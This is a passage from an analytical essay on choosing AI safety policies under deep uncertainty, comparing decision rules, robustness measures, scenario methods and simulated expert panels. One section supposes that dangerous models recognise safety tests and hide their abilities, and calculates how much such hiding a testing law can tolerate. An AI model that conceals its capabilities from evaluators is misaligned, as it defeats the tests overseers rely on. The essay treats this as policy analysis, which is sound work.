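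So a group can agree on every number in the first table and still disagree about the policy. Someone who picks the rule, or moves the pass mark from 60 to 40, can decide the outcome without mentioning a probability.

### Changing the list of futures

Suppose an expert now points out that people could lose control of AI in three ways: one system could seize critical computers, many systems could gradually take over institutions, or a system could copy itself beyond anyone's reach. The participants replace D with three futures, each with the same scores as before. At a pass mark of 60, testing still passes in three of the six futures, but the pause passes in four. The pause now wins, although nobody has learned anything about how likely loss of control is. It also has the higher average score, 62.5 to 48.3.

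The worst-case and regret rules are not affected by this, since repeating a column changes neither the lowest score nor the largest regret. Hurwicz proved that, if some other plausible conditions hold, no rule can both be unaffected by repeated columns and take account of how a policy does in futures between its best and worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains a simplified form of the theorem.

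The proof compares two policies across three futures. Policy X scores 0 in the first future and 100 in the other two, while policy Y scores 100 in the first and 0 in the other two. Each policy scores the same in the second and third futures, so if merging such futures makes no difference, the group can treat them as one. X then scores 0 and 100, and Y scores 100 and 0. If it also makes no difference which future gets which score, X and Y are equally good. A policy that succeeds in two of the three futures is therefore no better than one that succeeds in only one. A policy that scores 0, 50 and 100 can be no better than X and no worse than Y, so it is equally good too, which means that only the best and worst scores matter.

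Few people would accept that conclusion. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* calls the exclusive focus on best and worst cases too restrictive, and points out that the conditions nearly contradict one another. Adding the condition that a policy must be better if it does better in one future and no worse in the rest makes them contradictory, because X would then have to beat Y after all.

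Anyone who wants to count futures must therefore justify how they divided them, since the division matters. The obvious justification is that the listed futures are about equally likely, but that is a claim about probabilities. A group that won't make any such claim can at least check whether its choice stays the same when a future is split or merged with another. In the example, the choice of testing at a pass mark of 60 fails this check.

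### Changing the list of policies

Suppose a campaigner proposes a total ban on advanced AI, which scores 0 in A, B and C and 90 in D. The best available score in D rises from 70 to 90, so testing's regret there rises from 50 to 70. The pause's largest regret is still the 55 it has in B. The group that used regret must now switch from testing to the pause because the ban was proposed, even though it has no intention of adopting the ban.

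Analysts using RDM commonly define robustness by regret, which means that adding an option can change which of the others ranks first, even if the new option isn't chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, regard this as a strong reason not to define robustness that way. They compare it to an election in which a minor candidate enters the race and changes which of the other candidates wins. The problem is worrying for policy analysis because people can divide policies into versions almost without limit, so the list of options is partly arbitrary. The developers of RDM defend regret by saying that decision makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for passing up a better option. Ministers do care about that, but Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much less than keeping irrelevant options from changing the choice.

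With a fixed pass mark, the ban makes no difference, because it passes only in D and testing still passes in three futures. The ban can make a difference when the pass mark is based on regret. If a policy passes wherever its regret is at most 50, testing passes in all four futures before the campaigner speaks but in only three afterwards, which ties it with both its rivals.

### The probability at which the choice changes

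The participants can also ask how likely D would have to be for the pause to beat testing on expected value. Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely. Testing averages 76.7 across them and the pause 55, so testing is 21.7 points ahead if people keep control of AI. If they lose control, the pause is 50 points ahead. With *p* for the probability of D, the two are level when

21.7(1 − *p*) = 50*p*,

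which gives a *p* of about 30%. This is the break-even probability. Below it, testing has the higher expected value, and above it, the pause does. Light rules average 71.7 in the first three futures and score 0 in D, so they lose to testing at any probability.

Someone who puts the probability of losing control at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore both choose testing. However, this result depends on the scale. A score of 20 for testing in D implies that losing control of AI is somewhat worse than serious misuse under light rules. People who think losing control could mean extinction will find that absurd. If testing instead scores −10,000 in D, and light rules do no better, the pause is 10,070 points ahead in D and the break-even probability falls to about 0.2%. Both people should then choose the pause.

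| Testing's score in D | Break-even probability of D | Choice at 1% | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | Testing | Testing |
| −1,000 | 2% | Testing | Pause |
| −10,000 | 0.2% | Pause | Pause |

The two people choose different policies only if testing's score in D is between about −125 and −2,075. Outside that range, it doesn't matter to this choice whether the probability is 1% or 10%, and people would do better to discuss how bad losing control would be. That question may be no easier, because it involves the value of future generations, and people may differ over it by far more than a factor of ten. Designers of a questionnaire that allows only scores from 0 to 100 settle the question in advance without telling anybody.

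The new score affects the other rules very differently. Testing's largest regret rises from 50 to 10,070, so the group using regret switches to the pause. The group using a pass mark of 60 stays with testing because its rule counts a failure by 10,060 points the same as a failure by 40, which is a serious defect when choosing safeguards against catastrophe.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

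Bayesians, in this context, think that a rational person should assign definite probabilities to possible futures and choose by expected value. They can argue that if ministers who reject a safeguard are in effect judging catastrophe unlikely, so are these groups when they reject one. If A, B and C are equally likely, anyone who chooses testing over the pause on the original scores acts as if the probability of losing control were below 30%. It would be better to state and defend that probability than to leave it implicit in a rule.

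The probabilities implied by a choice can expose bad reasoning. Nehring (2009) shows this in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* with a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise must choose between a secular life, which scores −10 if God exists and 0 if not, and a religious life, which scores 9 if God exists and −1 if not. The religious life has the higher expected value if God's existence is more than 5% likely. Blaise can't settle on a probability but feels drawn to religion. His friend Denis points out that many rival gods promise the same reward and punish followers of the others. To choose any one faith, Blaise must act as if its god were at least 5% likely. He can't consistently think that if there are more than 20 such gods and he has the same evidence for each, so he settles on a secular life.

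The same check works on safeguards. If several possible catastrophes each call for an incompatible policy, and each policy is worth adopting only if its catastrophe is at least 30% likely, then at most three of the policies can be worth adopting. People who argue for each policy separately, because nobody can rule out the danger, are making Blaise's original mistake.

Nehring argues that a choice is robust when a person can endorse it, given all the alternatives, without arbitrarily favouring one reasonable view over another. Adding options can then be a good reason to change one's mind, as when Blaise saw from the rival faiths that his choice was arbitrary. Nehring doesn't conclude that Blaise should have started with a probability for each god. His argument is the best available defence of rules whose result depends on the list of policies, but it hardly helps the group that used regret,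 because adding the total ban only raises the standard in one future and doesn't show that choosing testing was arbitrary.

Some choices are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives a famous example in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given the bets set out in the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, as if red were more likely. But most would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No probabilities for red and black explain both preferences. Ellsberg describes such behaviour as deliberate and orderly. People who don't know the odds often lean towards caution without expecting the worst.

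The group that used regret is in a similar position. It chose testing before the campaigner proposed the ban and chose the pause afterwards, although the proposal was no evidence about D. If A, B and C are equally likely, the first choice implies that D's probability is below 30% and the second that it is above 30%. So the claim that everyone who chooses reveals a probability is false if taken literally. Bayesians can reply that these people are inconsistent, because a future in which two policies do equally well should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's bets, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in a pair, so on this view it should be irrelevant.

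That principle supports a good objection to the worst-case rule. Suppose nothing can help in D, so testing and the pause both score 0 there. Someone who looks only at the worst case must then rate them equally because of a disaster that nobody can affect, even though testing is 30 points better in A, 40 points better in B and only 5 points worse in C. Bayesians rightly ignore D in this case and choose testing.

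Their case is weaker when they tell people to act on a best guess. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy to "do your best with probabilities and values", and worry that the best policy for one guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. With the harsher score of −10,000 and a best guess of 0.1%, testing has the higher expected value, by about 12 points. But if 10% is the better estimate, its expected value is nearly 990 points lower than the alternative's.

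A careful Bayesian would still consider the 10% estimate. Someone unsure which estimate to trust can take a weighted average, and the stakes are so uneven that giving the 10% estimate a weight of only 1.2% is enough to favour the pause. Maximising expected value therefore gives people much of what they want from robustness, if they account for their own uncertainty and the size of the disaster. But they still have to choose the weights, and people who could not agree on a probability may not agree on those either.

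### Robust satisficing as a norm

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing could be a standard of good choice in its own right, and they raise two difficulties. Someone who says a policy does well in "most" futures seems to treat the futures as equally likely. It also isn't obvious why people should aim for a satisfactory result in most futures rather than the best result.

The example illustrates the first difficulty. If a policy gets one point for passing in a future and none for failing, and the four futures are equally likely, testing's expected score is three-quarters of a point and the pause's is half a point. Counting futures gives the same ranking. Splitting D changed the count because it raised the implied probability of losing control from a quarter to a half. Mogensen and Thorstad say it is hard for people who count futures to avoid the suspicion that they are bringing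 in probabilities "via the back door".

Mogensen and Thorstad think the position is more defensible when people count probabilities instead. A group that can't decide how likely D is keeps every probability that the evidence allows and checks over how much of that range a policy's expected value is acceptable. This counting would amount to assigning probabilities if exactly one probability in the range were correct and nobody knew which. But some philosophers hold that when the evidence is vague, beliefs should be equally vague, so no single probability is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They add that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one to find.

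Even if the reply works in principle, someone has to choose the range. If A, B and C remain equally likely, the original scores apply, and a policy needs an expected value of at least 60, then testing passes while the probability of D is below about 29%, and the pause passes once it is above 33%. If the range for D is 1% to 10%, testing passes throughout and the pause never does. If the range is 0 to 100%, which would include a figure like Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the pause passes in two-thirds of the range and testing in less than a third. A chair could therefore decide the result by admitting or excluding the most extreme experts.

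Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to address the second difficulty. Choosing the policy that is best in the most futures is like holding an election in which each voter names one favourite. Choosing the policy that is good enough in the most futures is like approval voting, in which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. With single votes, similar candidates can split their supporters. In the example, light rules are best in A and B and the pause is best in C and D, so they tie, and testing gets no votes. When the campaigner adds the ban, a stricter policy, it takes the pause's vote in D, and light rules win even though they are the most lenient option. Under approval voting with a fixed pass mark of 60, testing wins with or without the ban.

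Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a fixed pass mark suits catastrophes better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have prevented it. Regret in the technical sense would be zero, because no policy would have done better, but every policy would fall below a sensible pass mark.

The voting argument is convincing, but it only shows that approval voting beats voting for a single favourite. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting systems, with no pass mark, might be better than approval voting. In the example, if each policy gets two points wherever it ranks first and one wherever it ranks second, all three finish with four points. The futures' rankings therefore give no reason to prefer testing, which wins only because the pass mark was set at 60.

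Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion and say that the norm deserves more study. The example suggests that a pass mark makes good sense where the threshold means something outside the calculation, such as the number of attacks that network defenders can cope with, but less sense on a scale invented for the exercise. For the worst outcomes, people should also look at how badly each policy fails.

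### Structuring the decision

These objections concern how to choose from a finished table of policies, possible futures and consequences. Decision theorists usually assume that somebody has already built this table, whereas specialists in deep uncertainty spend most of their effort building it. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) says that choosing from the table isn't the main purpose of the specialists' methods, and suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in building it.

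One of Helgeson's examples is a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. Analysts began with the existing reservoirs and a target of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability, rather than with detailed forecasts of the local climate. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss that target. That left two states of the world, one too dry and one wet enough. Climate scientists then needed to judge only the chance of each, which is easier to do credibly than a full forecast.

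The same approach simplifies the AI example. With a pass mark of 60, testing fails only in D, so a group that starts with testing can merge A, B and C and concentrate on whether people will lose control of AI. The pause fails in A and B and passes in C and D, so a group that starts with the pause will end up asking whether AI will turn out well or badly, with misuse and loss of control grouped together. Whoever chooses the starting policy therefore influences which uncertainty the group discusses, even though the table is the same.

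Helgeson recognises this problem. Decision theorists generally assume that a fair process won't favour one policy when setting up the problem. These methods often do, and the resulting division of futures may suit the other policies badly. Merging A, B and C loses little information about testing, which scores 70 or 80 in each, but a lot about the pause, which scores anything from 40 to 75. Analysts can respond by repeating the exercise from several starting points. For a citizens' assembly, that would mean starting once from each serious proposal. This takes time, but it seems the least analysts should do.

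Regret also causes a problem at this stage. Helgeson notes that when analysts define failure by regret, changing the list of policies can change the conditions under which the original policy fails. With a regret limit of 50, testing fails in no scenario until the campaigner proposes the ban. It then fails in D, which gives the group a new scenario to worry about although nothing about the world has changed.

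The main advantage of focusing on structure is that people can add better policies. Suppose participants see that testing fails in D and the pause fails in A and B, so they combine testing with a pause that is much harder to trigger. If this fourth policy scores 75, 70, 70 and 60, it has the highest worst score (60) and the smallest maximum regret (25), and it meets the threshold of 60 in every future. It would still win under all these rules if somebody split D or proposed the ban.

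The fourth policy also narrows the disagreement between people who assign different probabilities. When testing scored −1,000 in D, the person at 1% wanted testing and the person at 10% wanted the pause. For both, the fourth policy has a higher expected value than the option they wanted. On the original scores, both would still prefer testing, but by less than five points at 1% and by half a point at 10%. If such a policy exists, the participants hardly need to settle which rule is correct. The scores are invented, however, and experts may find that triggers strict enough to spare harmless work are also too slow to stop a real loss of control.

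A related defence treats the methods as practical shortcuts. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* distinguishes what makes a decision right from how people should make it. Even if the right decision is the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected values may be a bad way to find it. Similarly, someone who calculated the value of each kindness to their family would probably be a poor relative. Under deep uncertainty, a full set of probabilities takes a lot of resources to produce and may reflect sparse data or the forecasters' biases, so a simpler procedure may lead to better decisions.

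This answers the Bayesian objection without denying that expected value matters, but it makes the case for the methods depend on empirical evidence. Doing without probabilities saves little effort in a table with four futures and much more in a study with thousands. Even then, a procedure that takes less effort is worth using only if it usually leads to good choices. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet check this against long-term results, because the methods are recent and the policies will take decades to play out. For now, the evidence has to come from less direct sources, such as simulations that compare the rules and experiments on how people use scenarios.

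### What break-even probabilities ask of people

A break-even probability is a compromise between the two camps. Bayesians can use it to make a choice consistent with expected value, but participants don't have to give a point estimate. On the original scores, they need only say whether losing control of AI is more or less than 30% likely, so even someone who would say only "somewhere under a quarter" can answer. Participants who answer differently at least know what they disagree about and which policies their disagreement affects.

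The 30% figure also depends on a judgement that A, B and C are equally likely. Someone who expects serious misuse will rate the pause more highly. If C gets half of the probability left after D, and A and B split the rest equally, the break-even probability falls to 23%. A person who gives D a 10% chance would switch to the pause only if C got more than about 74% of the remainder. So the participants don't need to agree on those probabilities either, as long as none of them is close to the break-even point. Analysts can show the break-even figure for several sets of weights and let people check whether their own views would change the answer.

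Break-even probabilities are least useful when they are tiny. If testing scores −10,000 in D, the choice depends on whether the chance of losing control is above or below 0.2%. People who accept the case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* can't say with any confidence that 0.1% is too low or 0.3% too high. The choice is easy for people who take 1% or 10% seriously, but a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is less than twice the break-even probability. For the worst catastrophes, participants may therefore get further by looking for a policy like the fourth one, which gives up so little in the good futures that even people who think disaster very unlikely can accept it.

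## What simulations show about rival measures and chosen scenarios

In the invented AI example, changing the rule changed which policy was chosen. But that example had only three policies and four futures, so the disagreement might disappear in a realistic study. Water planners can check this because they have working models of rivers and reservoirs and an uncertain climate to test them against. Several teams have applied different measures of robustness to a single problem and compared the rankings.

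### Ten measures on the same water systems

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared ten measures of robustness on three systems. In southern Adelaide, Australia, they scored 72 plans for desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes by how often supply would meet demand in 125 futures. At Lake Como in Italy, they scored 19 water-release policies under 28 climate projections, once for preventing floods and once for irrigating farms. On the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta, they scored 11 plans across 3,000 futures with different climates, land uses and dike strengths.

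For each pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two options in the same order. A figure of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means one is the reverse of the other. These are five of the 45 comparisons.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: floods | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score and maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
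| Worst score and average score | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximum regret and average score | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst score and best score | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Maximum regret and shortfall from the option's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Maximum regret and the plain average gave the same order for at least 89% of pairs in every case. So a group that chose the regret rule to avoid probabilities would have ranked these options much as if it had given every future the same probability. Such close agreement isn't guaranteed, but it casts doubt on the idea that using regret avoids assumptions about probability.

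The figures for Adelaide are low because many of the plans didn't meet demand in any year of their worst futures. The worst-case rule therefore scored all of those plans zero and couldn't rank them against each other. A group choosing AI safeguards could easily create the same problem by adding a future in which nothing works.

The 6% figure comes from a measure that adds up how far an option falls below its own median score in the worse half of futures. This gives better results to options with consistent scores, even if those scores are consistently low. In the AI example, the total ban scored 0 in three futures and 90 in the fourth. Because it never falls below its median of 0, it would rank above light rules, testing and the pause on this measure, although few people who asked for a "robust" policy would want it.

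Two measures can also order most pairs of plans the same way and still pick different winners. Eleven plans make 55 pairs, so 98% agreement on the Waas means the measures ordered one pair differently, and that pair could be the top two. In the AI example, the worst-case and regret rules order two of the three pairs the same way but differ on testing and the pause, and that pair decides the policy.

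According to McPhail and colleagues, rankings tend to match when the measures process the scores in similar ways and when the same options do better in most of the futures. The rankings start to differ when different options lead in different futures, as they do in the AI example. I therefore expect the choice of rule to matter more for AI than it did on the Waas.

The ten measures didn't include counting the futures in which an option reaches a pass mark. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) helps fill that gap by comparing two measures based on regret with two based on pass marks in water supply planning. A typical decision in that field is how high the risk of running short must be before a utility restricts demand. McPhail and colleagues report that the choice of measure in this study could significantly change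 which option came out best, although the two regret measures tended to agree. They also describe a study by Roach and colleagues that found large effects even between two pass-mark measures. One counts the futures in which an option passes, and the other measures how far conditions can move from a reference future before the option fails. People with very different catastrophe estimates would struggle to agree on the reference future.

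In 2016, Giuliani and Castelletti used the Lake Como policies and projections to compare five classic rules, including the worst case, the best case and maximum regret. According to McPhail and colleagues, they concluded that analysts should match the rule to the decision maker's preferences, because the wrong rule can make the system look worse than it is. That advice is reasonable when one operator runs a lake, but it is harder to follow when a hundred citizens have different attitudes to risk.

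Decision rules don't always conflict. In 2007, Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected value, a precautionary approach and RDM based on regret, and found that all three gave similar results. Analysts should therefore check whether the rules disagree in the case at hand. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures on European energy policy and recommend using several. They found it especially helpful to report a policy's average performance and its spread separately, so that people can see what they would give up for more consistency.

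All of this work took the list of outcomes as given. At Lake Como, storing more water helps farmers in summer but raises the risk of flooding the town. McPhail and colleagues ranked the policies separately for each purpose, and people cannot use any measure of robustness to decide how much flooding to accept for a good harvest.

### Can the choice of futures be neutral?

Analysts often try to stay neutral about probability by spreading their runs evenly over the range of each factor and letting the factors vary independently. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested whether this works. Their model covers the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of people and organisations hold water rights and those with older rights take their water first.

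They generated four sets of futures. The first spread conditions evenly around recent history, the second used climate projections, the third used reconstructions of the climate before modern records, and the fourth spread conditions evenly over a range wide enough to contain the other three. For each set, they calculated how much of the variation in water shortages each factor explained and how robust each user's supply was.

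The answers depended heavily on the set. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that both the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could "vary starkly". Analysts use such results to pick signposts for adaptive plans. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (Reed, 2020) reports that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can face very different threats, so an average over all farmers may describe hardly any of them.

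The invented testing law shows how the same thing could happen with AI. The original analysis allowed for up to three dangerous models a year from outside the law's reach. Suppose another team looks at recent history, finds no more than one such model a year, and uses that as its upper limit.

| Dangerous models from outside the law's reach | Futures in which the law fails | Variation explained by outside models | Variation explained by the miss rate | Variation explained by submissions |
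|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 a year | 28 of 100 | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 or 1 a year | 5 of 50 | 14% | 39% | 39% |

The remaining few percent come from the miss rate and submissions acting together. Neither team has stated a probability, but the first would tell the regulator to watch above all for thefts and foreign releases. The second would tell it to watch the tests and the number of submissions, and would call the law fairly robust.

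Treating the numbers of dangerous models at home and abroad as independent is also an assumption. Fast AI progress might raise both at once. If the first team drops the 40 futures in which one number is high and the other low, the law fails in 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%. If it instead drops the 40 in which both are high or both are low, the law fails in 23% of the remaining futures.

A wider range doesn't solve the problem, because if the analysts let the number of outside models run from 0 to 100, the law would fail in nearly every future and they would learn little about anything the regulator can control. Quinn and colleagues recommend working with several competing hypotheses about the future, because nobody can know which is most plausible. For AI, that would mean running the analysis once with futures that sceptics find believable and once with futures that worried experts find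 believable, and showing both results. A safeguard that does well in both sets has much better support than one that does well in a blend of them.

### A town, a lake and three worldviews

Disagreement about AI also involves values. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) tried to include values in the analysis. They imagine a town on a clean lake, where a proposed development would bring jobs and income to some people but pollute the lake and harm others. Nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take before it tips into a much worse state, how much the development will pollute, or how well the policies will work.

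Lempert and Turner took three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, a social science theory that links people's views of danger to how they think society should work. Hierarchists trust rules and expert management, individualists trust markets and personal choice, and egalitarians worry about powerful interests and the fragility of nature. Each worldview combines values with beliefs about facts. They ran RDM separately for each one, so no group had to accept another's account of the problem.

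A policy in the model is a set of four numbers: a target for pollution, how strictly to regulate once pollution passes the target, how strictly to respond to warnings, and how much job training to provide for a given level of unemployment. A search algorithm found the best available trade-offs for each worldview. The analysts then tested each group's preferred policy in the other groups' worlds and measured the regret. They call the resulting table a utopia–dystopia matrix because it shows how people would fare under their own policy if another group turned out to be right about the world.

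In a simple, hypothetical version using the AI example, one camp sees AI as a tool and expects one of three equally likely futures, A, B or C, in which people keep control. The other camp sees AI as an agent and expects future D, in which people lose control. The figures are the points each policy loses compared with the best of the original three policies.

| Policy | If the "tool" camp is right | If the "agent" camp is right |
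|---|---|---|
| Testing plus emergency powers, the "tool" camp's choice | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional pause, the "agent" camp's choice | 22 | 0 |
| Testing plus a pause that is much harder to trigger | 5 | 10 |

Neither camp ranks the combined policy first, but neither loses much by accepting it. The table does not include any estimate of how likely each camp is to be right.

In the lake study, the analysts had to add a new kind of policy to find a compromise, one that Lempert describes as "more acceptable to Egalitarians". It holds regulation at a constant level until development becomes clean enough, and only then relaxes it. Lempert and Turner then searched for versions that did well under several worldviews at once. The method could thus bridge a disagreement about which policy to adopt, even though the simulated groups kept their different beliefs about the lake and different ideas of a good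 outcome. Somebody had to notice what one group disliked about the original policies and design an alternative, because a better optimiser for those policies would not have been enough.

The differences in values and beliefs remained, which was partly the intention. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, a commentary on the study, argues that people who change their minds in a meeting typically change them back when they return to their own organisations and friends. A compromise that lets them keep their views may therefore last longer than a consensus. That seems right, and it suits AI because few people will give up a long-held view of the technology over a weekend.

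But no real hierarchist or egalitarian took part. The analysts wrote the worldviews and judged what each would accept. Linnerooth-Bayer notes that the method still needed to be demonstrated in a real dispute, where its sophistication might keep people from taking part. Real people may also refuse a trade-off even when the calculated loss is small. An egalitarian who thinks the developer has no right to pollute the lake at all won't be persuaded by a low regret score.

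Facilitators must also decide when a belief is too far from the science to include. Ecologists can rule out some claims about a lake. Much less of the science about advanced AI is settled, so a facilitator who excluded either Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom or LeCun's dismissal of it would be taking a side in the dispute that the method is supposed to work around.

### Could anyone model AI policy this way?

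Hydrologists can check at least parts of their models against records of rainfall, river flow and past floods, but nobody has similar records of people losing control of advanced AI, or of safeguards preventing it.

Contributors to AI safety forums have proposed exploratory models of AI governance. One suggests an agent-based model, which would simulate how governments, companies and users interact when each follows its own rules. Analysts would run it in tens of thousands of futures and look for policies that perform well across them. These proposals are outlines, with no results yet. A 2026 proposal recommends a shared open-source model that think tanks could adapt, and its author knew of nobody doing this work for AI governance. The author says existing simulations of AI futures mostly illustrate risks, address particular research questions or argue for particular policies. The author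 also worries that if many think tanks relied on one model, they would all make the same mistakes.

The problem extends to more established techniques. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed how organisations manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning advanced general-purpose systems. Risk management, safety engineering and hazard analysis all have large literatures, but their application to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", although some researchers have begun adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues also describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Anyone building an exploratory model would need to list possible misuses early, so this gap would limit the model however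 many times they ran it.

### Language models as expert panels

Part of the difficulty is the cost of expert time, which language models might reduce. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the panel to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required it to reach one conclusion on each item.

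The simulated panel chose 15 factors, gave each three possible states, and scored how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. That takes 1,890 scores, which would exhaust most human panels. A scenario counts as consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors together support most. There are over 14 million possible combinations, so the analysts simulated many random paths from 2025 to 2050, with added shocks. A second simulated panel then weighed criteria such as public acceptance and speed to choose a preferred path.

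This is a fast way to produce a first draft of scenarios, and the full transcripts, which run to over 250,000 words, let people check the reasoning behind any score. The consensus rule is a serious drawback for a dispute like the one about AI, because the scores record one agreed position and dissent appears only in the transcripts. RDM would instead run the model separately for each side's beliefs. The same language model also plays all five characters, so they share its training data, may share its blind spots, and aren't independent sources of evidence. If the subject were AI regulation, the company that made the language model would also have a stake in the answer.

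The consistency test could also remove the futures that people most need to examine. If a panel thinks rapid AI progress strongly discourages strict regulation, the test will tend to reject futures with both as inconsistent, although a citizens' assembly might want to know what strict regulation would do during rapid progress. Ross and Ross acknowledge a related limit. Their shocks disturb the influences that the panel has described, but the method doesn't model sudden breaks after which the system works differently, as it might if people lost control of AI.

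Simulated panels therefore seem most useful for extending a list of futures that people have already written, for instance by suggesting combinations the group overlooked. They give no reason to remove a future from the list. Whether citizens, experts or officials should write the list in a public process is a separate question of legitimacy.

### When nobody knows how the harm would happen

If every dangerous model recognises the tests and hides its abilities, the testing law does nothing and fails in 80 of the 100 futures instead of 28. Analysts could run the original simulation a million times without discovering this, because extra runs only make the estimate more precise under the same assumptions.

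People usually learn more from a safeguard's failure in a simulation than from a pass. If a safeguard fails in even one believable future, its supporters have to improve it or explain why the modelled mechanism that caused the failure is wrong. Thousands of passes show only that the safeguard copes with the mechanisms in the model.

Once someone has thought of a mechanism, though, a model can help even if nobody knows how common it is. Let *q* be the share of dangerous models that hide their abilities from the tests. Take a future in which developers submit six dangerous models, the tests miss 30% of those that don't hide, and one more model comes from outside. The number reaching the public is

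*D* = 6 × (*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)) + 1,

which stays within the pass mark of four as long as *q* is no more than about 29%. The participants don't have to estimate *q*. They learn how much hiding the law can tolerate, and testers can then look for evidence that the true figure is well above or below that.

Nobody can calculate such a limit for a mechanism nobody has thought of, so the case for a safeguard must rest on features that help whatever the cause, such as being able to withdraw any model quickly. A simulation can check whether withdrawing a model within, say, three days would stop the kinds of harm people have described, but not whether three days would be soon enough for a kind they haven't.

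## What experiments show about people who choose with scenarios

A computer comparing policies applies whatever rule the analysts give it, but people shown several futures without probabilities may just choose the policy that best suits the future they think most likely. Leaving out the probabilities would then only hide the ones people are using. Several experiments are relevant to this concern, although many of them involve fisheries, freight or bets on coloured balls rather than AI.

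### Scenarios compared with forecasts

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a lot of uncertainty. Participants could explore a large set of strategies with a decision-support tool, which presented the uncertainty to some as forecasts and to the rest as scenarios. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, seemingly mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

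In Columbia University's project plan, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, participants work alone or in groups to set catch limits for an imaginary fishery, and learn that scientists disagree about how many fish it can sustain. One adaptive strategy satisfies the conflicting goals under a wide range of assumptions, but participants have to work it out because it isn't on the starting list. The researchers expected scenarios to help participants find it. Since participants with scenarios explored the options much as the others did, scenarios seem to have affected the final choice more than the search for better options.

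This is good evidence that the format matters, but it doesn't show that people with scenarios choose without using probabilities. Someone who dwells on the worst future may have come to think it more likely. The fishery was also a favourable case because one strategy did well in almost every future, so people who feared the worst and people who wanted a decent result in most futures could agree on it. In the invented AI example, people who look at the worst scores choose the pause, while people who count the futures in which a policy scores 60 or above choose testing. If scenarios mainly draw attention to the worst case, they will push an assembly towards the pause, and anyone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could fairly complain that the method favours the other side.

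### How scenarios affected professionals

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied executives, government planners and other specialists at three workshops for American transport agencies. The agencies wanted advice on real investments for the next 30 years.

The experts first said privately which investments they supported and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts read their scenario and discussed it in a group of about 10 to 15. They judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in that scenario by allocating 100 points and a few vetoes. They then answered the original questions again, heard from the groups with the other scenarios, and answered a third time.

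At a seaport, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements about investments after reading a single scenario. For investments that the group had found useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changes were favourable. For those it had found wasteful, 48 of the 70 changes were unfavourable. The experts' judgements thus tended to shift towards what suited the future they had read about, although they knew that other groups had different ones. Part of this pattern may come from the design, because the experts' own votes decided what counted as useful, and some may have followed their colleagues rather than the scenario. Still, an assembly that gives each table a different future should expect the tables to favour different policies.

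Seeing all the scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. At the port, average confidence was 81% before and after, even though 69% of individual judgements changed. Phadnis and colleagues describe earlier experiments with students that had opposite results. In 1993, Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate. Scenarios therefore can't be relied on to reduce overconfidence about AI.

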